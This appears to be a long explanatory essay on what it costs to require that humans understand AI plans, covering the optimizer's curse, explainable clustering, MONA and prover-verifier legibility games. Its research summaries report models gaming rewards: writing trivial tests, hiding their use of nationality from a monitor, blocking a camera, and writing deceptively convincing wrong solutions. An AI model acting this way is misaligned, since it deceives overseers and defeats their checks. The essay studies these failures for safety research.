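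The share of passes that belong to guessers depends on how many candidates guess. If half the candidates guess and the other half are right 80% of the time, only about one pass in 40 belongs to a guesser. If nine in ten guess, nearly one pass in five does. Retakes raise both groups' chances of passing. With a second attempt on new questions, the chance rises to 96% for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time and to 4% for a guesser. A guesser allowed ten attempts has a 19% chance.

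A perfect score on 20 altered versions doesn't show that a reviewer's mistakes are rare. A reviewer who is wrong about one in seven still has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, the reviewer would need 299 right answers in a row.

Rare dangers are even harder to test for. If a dangerous interaction shows up in one altered version in a hundred, 20 randomly chosen questions will miss it 82% of the time. Even if a question does cover it, the reviewer might get that one wrong and still pass with 19, without realising that a fallen line could stay live in the street. The city could make such a question compulsory, but only for dangers that somebody has already noticed.

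A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show why the reviewer gave it. Examiners could ask for a short reason with each answer, but they would need someone competent to mark the reasons.

### Can people game the test?

Shen and Tamkin had trouble with cheating before their main study. In their first pilot, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. In a later pilot, screen recordings showed people scrolling between questions to work out answers from code printed elsewhere in the quiz. The researchers then spread the questions over several pages so that the code in one question no longer revealed the answers to others.

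Reviewers could also study for the test instead of the plan. This is a serious problem if the questions stay the same from year to year or reviewers know which switches will be covered. It matters less if examiners choose new alterations after reviewers have finished studying. Researchers who taught chess grandmasters a machine's ideas similarly tested them on new positions. An engineer who prepares by working through hundreds of varied failures learns how the plan behaves, but may learn this only for the kinds of failure that examiners tend to use.

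Many questions can be written without anyone already understanding the plan, which matters because anyone who did could review it themselves. Software can alter the plan at random, run each version in the simulator and record what happens, so nobody needs to know in advance which changes will be revealing. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal similarly show people randomly chosen variations on a case and compare their predictions with what the model does.

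But errors in the simulator can make the official answers wrong. If it models batteries as supplying as much current to a short circuit as the main grid does, it will show the relays cutting off a fallen line. An engineer who correctly answers that they won't will lose a mark. The city should therefore let reviewers challenge the official answers, and have a second team of specialists write questions about what the simulator leaves out. Those specialists need to know how grids fail, which requires much less than understanding the whole plan. If a plan relies on science nobody knows, there may be no such specialists.

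### Explanations that make people confident

A planner's explanations may make reviewers more confident without improving their understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source, and includes AI among the sources that could contribute to this illusion. If developers reward a planner whenever reviewers say they understand, it will learn to produce whatever makes them say so, even if it has no intent to mislead them.

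Prediction tests are a reasonable defence against explanations that only reassure, since reassurance doesn't help a reviewer predict which district will lose power. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not indicate how much the explanations helped them predict a model's behaviour. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen and colleagues similarly found that how plausible a language model's explanation seemed did not indicate how well people could use it to predict the model's other answers.

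Their method also covers incomplete explanations. A model might explain that a monkey would not outlive a human because people live for about 80 years. People then judge whether that explanation implies an answer to a different question. If it doesn't, the researchers exclude the question from the accuracy score and separately measure how widely the explanation applies. A yes-or-no test hides such gaps by forcing people to guess. The city should let its reviewers answer "I can't tell" and count those answers against approval.

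A planner could still learn to explain only what the test covers, particularly if developers train it on reviewers' scores. The city can prevent this by withholding both the questions and the scores from the planner, but then the planner loses the feedback that would best help it learn to explain its plans.

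## When is an understood plan worth more than a seemingly better opaque one?

The capability cost of the comprehension requirement is the value of the best available plan minus the value of the best plan that reviewers understand, plus the cost of delay and of the reviewers' labour:

capability cost = V(best available plan) − V(best understood plan) + delay + labour

Suppose the planner's best plan for the city's grid would prevent $12 million of blackout damage, and the best plan the engineers understand would prevent $10 million. If storms do another $500,000 of damage while the engineers study the plans, and the engineers' time costs $300,000, the capability cost is $2.8 million. If they understand none of the plans, their best option is to leave the grid alone, which prevents no damage.

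By this definition, the requirement can never improve the outcome, because every understood plan is also available without it. But nobody knows the plans' true values, so without the requirement the city would carry out the plan with the best score, which may not be the best plan.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so choosing the highest estimate also favours overestimated options.

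If three options are all worth exactly zero and their estimates have independent errors of typically about 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, so people who choose that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment at about 2. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler calculated that if each of three options is worth 1 more than the next, people who choose the highest estimate pick the best option 73% of the time and their average disappointment is 0.54. If the options are 3 apart, they pick the best one 98% of the time and the disappointment is almost zero.

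The city's relay table probably suffers from the winner's curse. The planner searched a huge number of tables for the one that did best in the simulator, and the same simulator provides the only evidence that the table cuts blackouts by a third. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reports that 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* evaluated a policy this way, using a model estimated from data, and demonstrates that the method can show large benefits that don't exist. Testing the relay table on fresh simulated storms would remove the error that comes from luck with the storms, but not any error that comes from flaws in the simulator.

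Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what such options are usually worth, moving unreliable estimates further. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, this lowers the winner's expected value without changing which option wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore treats choosing the best option and estimating its value as separate aims that need different corrections. The city needs good estimates of value because it has to compare an opaque plan's unreliable score with an understood plan's reliable one.

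### A worked comparison

Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error. The city can take the top-scoring of 1,000 opaque plans or the top-scoring of 50 understood plans. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for the opaque plans but only 0.25 for the understood plans, because the engineers can check the understood plans' scores against what they know about the grid.

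If *s* is the spread of the errors, the scores have a spread of √(1 + *s*²). Let *m* be the average of the highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with a spread of 1, which is about 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 2.25 for 50. The winning score then averages *m* × √(1 + *s*²). True values account for a fraction 1/(1 + *s*²) of the variance in scores, so on average that fraction of the winning score is real. Multiplying the two gives the average true value of the winner:

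*m* / √(1 + *s*²)

The winning opaque plan is worth 3.24/√5, or about 1.45, on average, and the winning understood plan is worth 2.25/√1.0625, or about 2.18. The opaque winner is worth less even though its average score is much higher, at 7.25 against 2.32.

| Choice | Spread of errors | Average winning score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring of 50 understood plans | 0.25 | 2.32 | 2.18 |
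| Best-scoring of 1,000 opaque plans | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| | 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| | 1.1 | 4.82 | 2.18 |
| | 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| | 4 | 13.36 | 0.79 |

The two choices break even when the opaque plans' errors have a spread of about 1.1. With a spread of 2, the capability cost is still about 1 before delay and labour, because the 1,000 plans include a much better one. But the city can't identify that plan, and would lose 0.73 on average if it dropped the requirement and trusted the scores. Reviewing the 50 plans is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.73.

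A city that knew how unreliable its scores were could correct them all and choose freely among the 1,050 plans. It would then pick an opaque plan about one time in 25, and would gain less than 0.01 on average from having that option. Requiring plans to be understood therefore sacrifices almost nothing in this example, though it would sacrifice a lot if the errors in the opaque plans' scores had a spread of 0.5.

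These results depend on how much understanding a plan improves the accuracy of its score. If the engineers' checks reduced the spread of the errors only from 2 to 1.2, the advantage of the understood plans would disappear. The results also depend on the assumption that understood plans are as good on average as opaque ones. If they were worse by 0.73, the two choices would again be equal.

### Rare gains and rare disasters

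Extremely good or bad plans may be more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose one opaque plan in 10,000 is worth 20. A batch of 1,000 then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such plan, whose score will stand out even with errors of 2. The average value of the top-scoring opaque plan rises from 1.45 to about 3.2, well above the 2.18 for understood plans. With only 50 understood plans, the same odds would add just 0.1 or so to their average. Restricting AI systems to understood plans therefore sacrifices a lot in any field where a few discoveries supply most of the value.

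However, a very high score can also come from a very large error. If a bug in the simulator gives one worthless plan in 1,000 a score of about 20, these plans will outnumber the real discoveries ten to one. A plan with a score of 20 would then be worth only about 1.8 on average, less than the best of the understood plans.

The risk of rare disasters strengthens the case for understood plans. Suppose one opaque plan in 100 would cause a disaster that the simulator doesn't model and that reduces the plan's value by 100. The average value of the top-scoring plan then falls by 1, from 1.45 to 0.45. Even if the scores were otherwise perfect, the top-scoring opaque plan would be worth only 2.24 on average. Understood plans can cause disasters too, but reviewers who caught nine in ten of them would reduce the average loss to 0.1.

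This calculation assumes that disasters are no more common among high-scoring plans than among others, but they may well be. A relay that almost never trips leaves fewer customers without power in the simulator, but it may also leave a fallen line live in the street. If such a dangerous shortcut adds 3 to the score of one plan in 100, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will contain it more than a quarter of the time. No benefit in the table above is large enough to make up for that risk of losing 100.

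### When a simple alternative probably exists

Requiring a plan that humans understand sacrifices little capability if some understood plan is nearly as good as the best one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that models that make predictions from noisy data usually meet this condition, because an understandable model can predict about as well as the best one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she reasons that if many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. Statisticians call this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently.

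Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the argument into theorems. They count a model as good if its error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Suppose a fraction *r* of all models are good, and the *m* simple models are like a random sample of all models. The chance that no simple model is good is then about (1 − *r*)^*m*. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, 526 simple models bring this chance down to about 0.5%. If only 0.1% are good, reaching the same chance takes more than 5,000 simple models.

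The same formula applies to the city's 50 understood plans. If 5% of all plans are nearly as good as the best, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 is that good. If only one plan in 1,000 is, the chance falls to 5%.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, simple models are not a random sample. Another of their theorems instead requires that every good model has a simple one close to it, and that models close to each other perform similarly. Open-ended plans can violate both conditions. People tend to understand plans that resemble familiar ones, which may all be far from the best. And two nearly identical relay tables can perform very differently if they differ in the one setting that decides whether a fault spreads.

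An understood plan can also be worth more when the data are noisy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin describes predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that included electrical data from as far back as the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors. Power engineers could follow the simple model, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. In cases like this, understanding a plan helps people improve it as well as estimate its value.

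Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker where there is little noise. For example, a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and complex neural networks dominate such tasks, as they do in language. The city's problem is only partly noisy. Storms are unpredictable, but physics largely determines what a given relay table does when a particular line fails.

To judge whether a search for a simple alternative is likely to succeed, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods on the same data. Similar results are a sign that many good models exist. The city could likewise ask for several very different relay tables. If they perform about equally well, the city should have the planner look specifically for one that engineers can understand, because an ordinary search can easily miss it. According to Rudin, a popular 1984 method for building decision trees led people to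 think simple trees were less accurate, but modern computers can find accurate simple trees within minutes.

### The price of explainability

For some problems, theorists can prove how much worse a solution becomes when it has to be explainable. The best-studied case is clustering, which means sorting data points, such as a supermarket's customers, into *k* groups of similar ones. Each group has a centre, and a clustering's score is the sum of the points' distances to their centres (*k*-medians) or of the squared distances (*k*-means), with lower scores being better. The best clustering may combine every feature of the data in ways that are hard to describe.

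Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, call a clustering explainable if it comes from a small decision tree. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, for example whether a customer is over 40, and each of the *k* endpoints is one group. The price of explainability is the cost of the best such tree divided by the cost of the best clustering of any kind, on the data that makes this ratio largest. Laber and Murtinho (2021), in *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems*, describe this price as the "unavoidable loss" from requiring an explainable result.

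With two groups, the price is at most 2 for *k*-medians and 4 for *k*-means. For more groups, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that the *k*-medians price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1))

This ratio is about 3.8 for 10 groups and 6.2 for 100. It grows like the natural logarithm of the number of groups, *k*, and for some constructed data no tree can do much better. The ratio for *k*-means is far higher, at least proportional to *k*, because squaring the distances makes badly misplaced points count much more.

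The sum comes from a procedure that draws random thresholds until every centre has its own branch. In the worst case, a point lies 1 unit from its own centre and a much greater distance *D* from all the others. While *j* distant centres remain on the point's branch, the next threshold separates the point from its own centre with a probability of about 1/(*jD*). The point would then be assigned to a centre about *D* away, so this risk adds 1/*j* to its expected distance. As *j* falls from *k* − 1 to 1, these additions make up the sum in brackets, and the point's original distance is the other 1. Kulkarni (2026) reports in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* that an AI research agent proved that a method without randomness can match this guarantee if the number of groups or features is fixed.

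The price of explainability is usually low on real data. In *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024) cite experiments in which it was close to 1 on several real datasets, and they prove that it stays low when groups are far apart and extreme points are rare. They also warn that a tree can put nearly every point in the right group and still have a high price, because a few mistakes can raise it sharply.

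These numbers don't carry over to a power grid, because nobody has an exact measure of a plan's value or an agreed list of the plans that count as explainable. But the proofs show how requiring comprehension could make a plan much worse. Dasgupta and colleagues describe data that a tree with *k* − 1 levels can sort without error, while any shallower tree must group two different points together, which makes it infinitely worse by comparison. If a grid needs a plan with eleven contingencies and its engineers can follow only ten, the loss may likewise have no limit.

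There may also be a good understood plan that no one can find. Gupta and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always come close to the best explainable clustering. *SpEx* (2025) notes that more flexible trees can reproduce any *k*-means clustering exactly, so explaining the clustering no longer makes it worse, although these trees are arguably harder to understand.

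### Plans that people expect

Robotics researchers have studied a similar trade-off for plans. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by Sarath Sreedharan, Anagha Kulkarni and Subbarao Kambhampati, calls a robot's plan explicable if it is close to what an observer expects. An explicable planner scores a plan by adding its cost to a penalty for its distance from the nearest expected plan, and looks for the lowest total. The robot can't always carry out the expected plan, which may be impossible or have far too high a cost.

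Instead of changing its plan, a robot can change what people expect by explaining. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, wrote a program that weighs one against the other by minimising

length of the explanation + *α* × extra cost of the plan

where *α* sets how much the extra cost matters. In their example, a robot is searching a damaged building while its commander follows on an old map. The robot can clear away rubble and take a route close to the one the commander expects, or use a shorter route through a collapsed wall and explain how the building has changed.

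One study tested such plans on 27 people. The robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. Compromise plans averaged 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that came with no explanation averaged 16. These averages come from different sets of maps, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a few well-chosen corrections can greatly reduce a plan's cost. The comprehension requirement would allow the lowest-cost plans as long as the commander understood them after the corrections.

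The city's engineers would probably need much more than a few corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has an accurate model of what the person believes, and that once the map is right, the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Nobody can do that for several thousand relay settings. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) adds that its method fails when the person and the robot use different kinds of model, as they would if a plan relied on concepts that people lack. Even in simple problems, finding the right explanation can be slow. In one bartending task, the running time rose from 19 seconds to about an hour and a half as the number of differences between the two models grew from two to ten.

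Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest changing the surroundings so that people more readily expect good plans. A restaurant could put up barriers that make a robot waiter's roundabout route look natural. It would only have to install them once, whereas the robot would otherwise have to take a worse route on every trip. The city could rebuild its grid as districts with only a few connections between them, so that engineers could follow any later plan more easily, but the districts would then be less able to share power when one ran short. The book's extreme case is a robot locked in a cage, which behaves in a perfectly explicable way but never achieves its goals.

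## What does an agent lose if it learns only strategies its overseer foresees?

Developers could train a planner so that it has no incentive to learn strategies people can't follow, instead of relying on reviewers to reject its opaque plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training rewards the agent only for its next step, and an overseer, either a person or another AI model, gives higher rewards to steps that seem likely to help later.

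In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, three of the Google DeepMind researchers who developed the method, compare the strategies people understand to the area lit by a spotlight at night. People can evaluate what an agent does inside the light but can only guess about anything outside it. Reinforcement learning can lead an agent outside the light. For example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Much research on oversight tries to widen the light, for example by giving overseers better tools. MONA instead stops rewarding the agent for strategies that lead outside it.

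### Two ways of looking ahead

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in each situation *s*, the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected *V*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and *V* is the total reward the agent goes on to collect from there. A step that leads to high rewards later gets credit for them, even if nobody knows why it worked. MONA replaces the second term:

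*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

*A* is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. She can read the agent's explanation or commission months of research to make the forecast, but she cannot use the action's observed outcome.

Suppose the city trains a planner that first prepares the grid and then operates it during a season of storms. The planner gets more reward when the meters record fewer blackouts. The table compares three possible first steps, each with an immediate cost of 1.

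| First step | Immediate reward | Later recorded reward | Overseer's forecast | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put meters in every district | −1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Put meters only where power rarely fails | −1 | 9 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| Use a relay setting nobody can explain | −1 | 12 | 0 | 11 | −1 |

The second step hides blackouts and the third prevents them, but this difference doesn't show in the recorded rewards. Ordinary training favours both over the first step, while MONA favours the first because the overseer sees no benefit in the other two. MONA therefore discourages the second step even if she doesn't notice that it is a trick, but the city also loses its best option, the third step.

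Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as a trick that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward, with no single step enough alone. They prove that an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result of its action and the overseer's opinion of that action.

Like Christiano's approval-directed agents, MONA does not meet the comprehension requirement, because the trained agent may act without review. But a planner trained with MONA should propose fewer plans that reviewers have to reject because they can't understand them.

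### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments that they designed to make multi-step reward hacking easy to observe. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

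Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the full problem. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on thorough tests the researchers had held back. The MONA model also tried easy tests during training, but it never learned to rely on them, because writing them earned no credit when the code later passed them. The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

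The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted the model to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitoring model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at it. But in the data they built, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, whereas comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

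In five runs of each method, the MONA model scored close to 70%, the best possible result without nationality. The ordinary model scored nearly perfectly, and the monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's stayed about the same, which showed that the ordinary model had been using the forbidden information undetected. The MONA model lost about 30 percentage points because it did without that information, as the designers had intended.

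The third environment is a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 point for each box, minus a small penalty for every move, so it can earn more by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes. Under the designers' scoring, however, a second box cancels the credit for the first.

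Here the researchers could vary how many steps of real reward the agent took into account, from one, which is MONA, to all 50, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. When the overseer's forecasts were accurate, the one-step agent behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without hacking. A longer horizon can make up for an overseer's poor foresight, but it risks letting the agent discover tricks.

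The researchers also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from their released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

All three experiments are better evidence of MONA's benefits than of its drawbacks. In each, the main strategy the overseer's feedback missed was one the designers didn't want, so avoiding it could hardly make the true result worse. To measure how much capability is lost with MONA, researchers would need tasks in which ordinary training also finds excellent strategies that nobody foresees, like the third step in the city's table.

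### How much depends on the overseer

In theory, a MONA agent need not lose anything. Farquhar and colleagues prove that its strategy is optimal if the overseer's forecasts equal the future reward from the best possible play. However, an overseer who could forecast this would already know the value of every position the agent might reach.

The MONA paper's second theorem covers an overseer who is good at the task but not perfect. It assumes she correctly forecasts how much reward she would earn if she took over after the agent's next action. The agent picks the action with the best forecast. Her own choice is always among its options, so it does at least as well as she would, whereas a perfect imitator would only match her. MONA can therefore produce an agent that outperforms its overseer, because she only has to recognise good steps and the agent can search through far more steps than she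 could.

Errors in the forecasts limit this advantage. Suppose the overseer tries to forecast the reward from the best possible play, and each forecast is off by at most *e*. The forecast for a worse action may be up to *e* too high and the forecast for the best action up to *e* too low, so each choice loses at most 2*e*, and *T* choices lose at most 2*eT*. In a 50-step task, errors of 0.01 could add up to a loss of 1, as much as the reward for a box in the grid. A single error can also cause a large loss if the overseer sees no value in a brilliant move.

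The loss also depends on how the overseer makes her forecasts. In the strictest version, she approves an action only if it would help her complete the task herself. This is very safe, but it rules out any plan she couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer to have her predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, since judging a plan is easier than inventing and executing one. She could also rely on a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. That would allow more strategies, but traders might correctly predict a high score without caring whether the agent earned it honestly, and there might be no single person who understands the plan. Only the first two versions do much to ensure that a human understands what the agent plans to do.

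If the overseer instead bases her approval on what happens when the plan runs, the original problem returns. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval score. The agent being trained again learned to use nationality. If the overseer watches the agent's own full run in the real world and rewards each step based on the outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

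Real overseers can't supply exact forecasts, so Heath tested approval that software had learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This doesn't show that MONA makes agents much less capable, because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent more useful or bring the hacking back.

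### Objections and replies

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. Some of the coding agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned its expected answer. A penalty for long code removed the advantage of doing this, but it worked only because the designers knew what to discourage. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single action is easier to judge than a long sequence and usually does less damage. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. It may be hard to know how small that is for a far more capable agent. An email that would be harmless from a weak agent could be dangerous from one that is very good at persuasion.

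The agent also still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval by misleading her. One reader of the blog post suggested that it would learn actions that impress its judges and achieve nothing. One of the researchers replied that a weak agent would probably be somewhat inefficient but still useful. If the overseer mistakenly approves a click on the wrong link while the agent books a restaurant, she can see the mistake in the history and approve going back. This reply is less reassuring for a planner that understands grids better than its overseer, since she may never recognise the mistake. Letting the agent explain its actions can help her see their value, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may also make single-step hacking more likely.

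Another commenter proposed that human raters compare possible next steps while AI systems debate them. Raters would mark down a leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one, and favor several small steps that reach the same conclusion. This would bring MONA closer to the comprehension requirement, and part of the agent's loss in capability would be the extra steps it has to take. It would lose a good conclusion only if no chain of understandable steps led to it.

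If the overseer is an AI model, developers could also ask it to choose the actions itself. The researchers reply that the agents' true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model experiments. In the loan experiment, the agent and the monitor began as the same model. The coding experiment is weaker evidence, because the researchers told only the agent to program badly. Neither experiment directly compared MONA with an overseer that chose the actions itself.

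MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. The steps that look best to the overseer could happen to lead to one. An agent might also have picked up its own goals during training, and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA doesn't reward such behaviour, but it doesn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one that training optimises for.

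### When the trade is worthwhile

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents won't learn strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. They think this is probably a good trade for systems far more capable than people, where a mistake could be catastrophic and the overseer might never notice it. They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 because the possible harm was still limited and developers could usually detect bad behaviour and correct the reward.

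They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can produce an agent that evades it, much as a weak antibiotic can leave resistant bacteria behind. For the same reason, a city that can't tolerate a live power line in the street shouldn't train its planner against an unreliable live-line detector and then assume the street is safe when the detector finds nothing.

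When a commenter asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked, one of the researchers answered that it often lowers the measured reward and that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. The second reason has weakened since then. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a required tool without really using its output, and lists MONA among the ways to address deception. Readers also asked for trials on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers wanted such trials too, but the core team had moved on to other work.

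## What do readable answers and reasoning cost language models?

MONA limits which strategies a model learns. Developers can instead let a model find any solution but train it to write solutions that people can check. Researchers have measured how much this reduces capability, mostly on problems with known answers.

Training a model only to be correct can make its work hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model, according to OpenAI's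 *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who couldn't solve the problem alone. The prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role.

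Ideally, the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions, a property called completeness. The verifier should also reject every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write, which is called soundness. Without soundness, a wrong solution could pass just by being persuasive.

Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
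2. The prover, told at random to be helpful or sneaky, learns by reinforcement learning to write solutions that suit its role and convince the new verifier.

Both models then return to their starting state for the next round, but the verifier's examples now include the sneaky prover's latest tricks. The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem:

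| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, scores 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, scores 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct or wrong, scores average or below | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, but it worked less well. They suspect the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

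The sneaky prover's mistakes were obvious at first and became subtler in later solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies by five both times and makes the father 75 instead of 45.

The game worked best when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The main experiments used a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father gave the answer as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

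### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They had 75 people make nearly 16,000 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, and were correct much more often.

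The easy-to-check solutions were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the former and 80% for the latter. This 20-point difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give answers that are easy to check. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half the gain from training for correctness, which implies that the model was right about 40% of the time before this training.

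Making solutions more legible isn't always worth the loss in accuracy. Suppose a legible model gets 60% of its solutions right and a less legible one gets 80% right, and reviewers misjudge 10% of the legible solutions and 20% of the others. Out of 100 solutions from each model, reviewers accept 54 correct and 4 wrong ones from the legible model, and 64 correct and 4 wrong ones from the other, so the less legible model is the better choice. But this calculation assumes that reviewers misjudge correct and wrong solutions equally often. In the experiment, people's accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where good checking matters most.

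The case for legibility is also stronger if a model might try to mislead people, but the evidence on this is weaker. In a pilot with only ten people, participants became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that their figures may exaggerate how much readability lowers performance, because the prover had to use the same text to work out its answer and explain it. A mathematician who could write only polished proofs, with no rough notes, would probably solve fewer problems too.

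### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee use separate models for the two jobs. They first train a solver only to get correct answers. They then leave it unchanged and train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

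They tested this on 1,024 grade-school maths problems, using a solver and translator with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a verifier with 1.5 billion. They also trained a model with their own version of the ordinary game.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

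The legibility tax was 34.7 percentage points with the ordinary game and 0.1 with the translator, so separating the two jobs removed almost all of it. However, Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, and they suggest that letting it do so might also reduce the tax.

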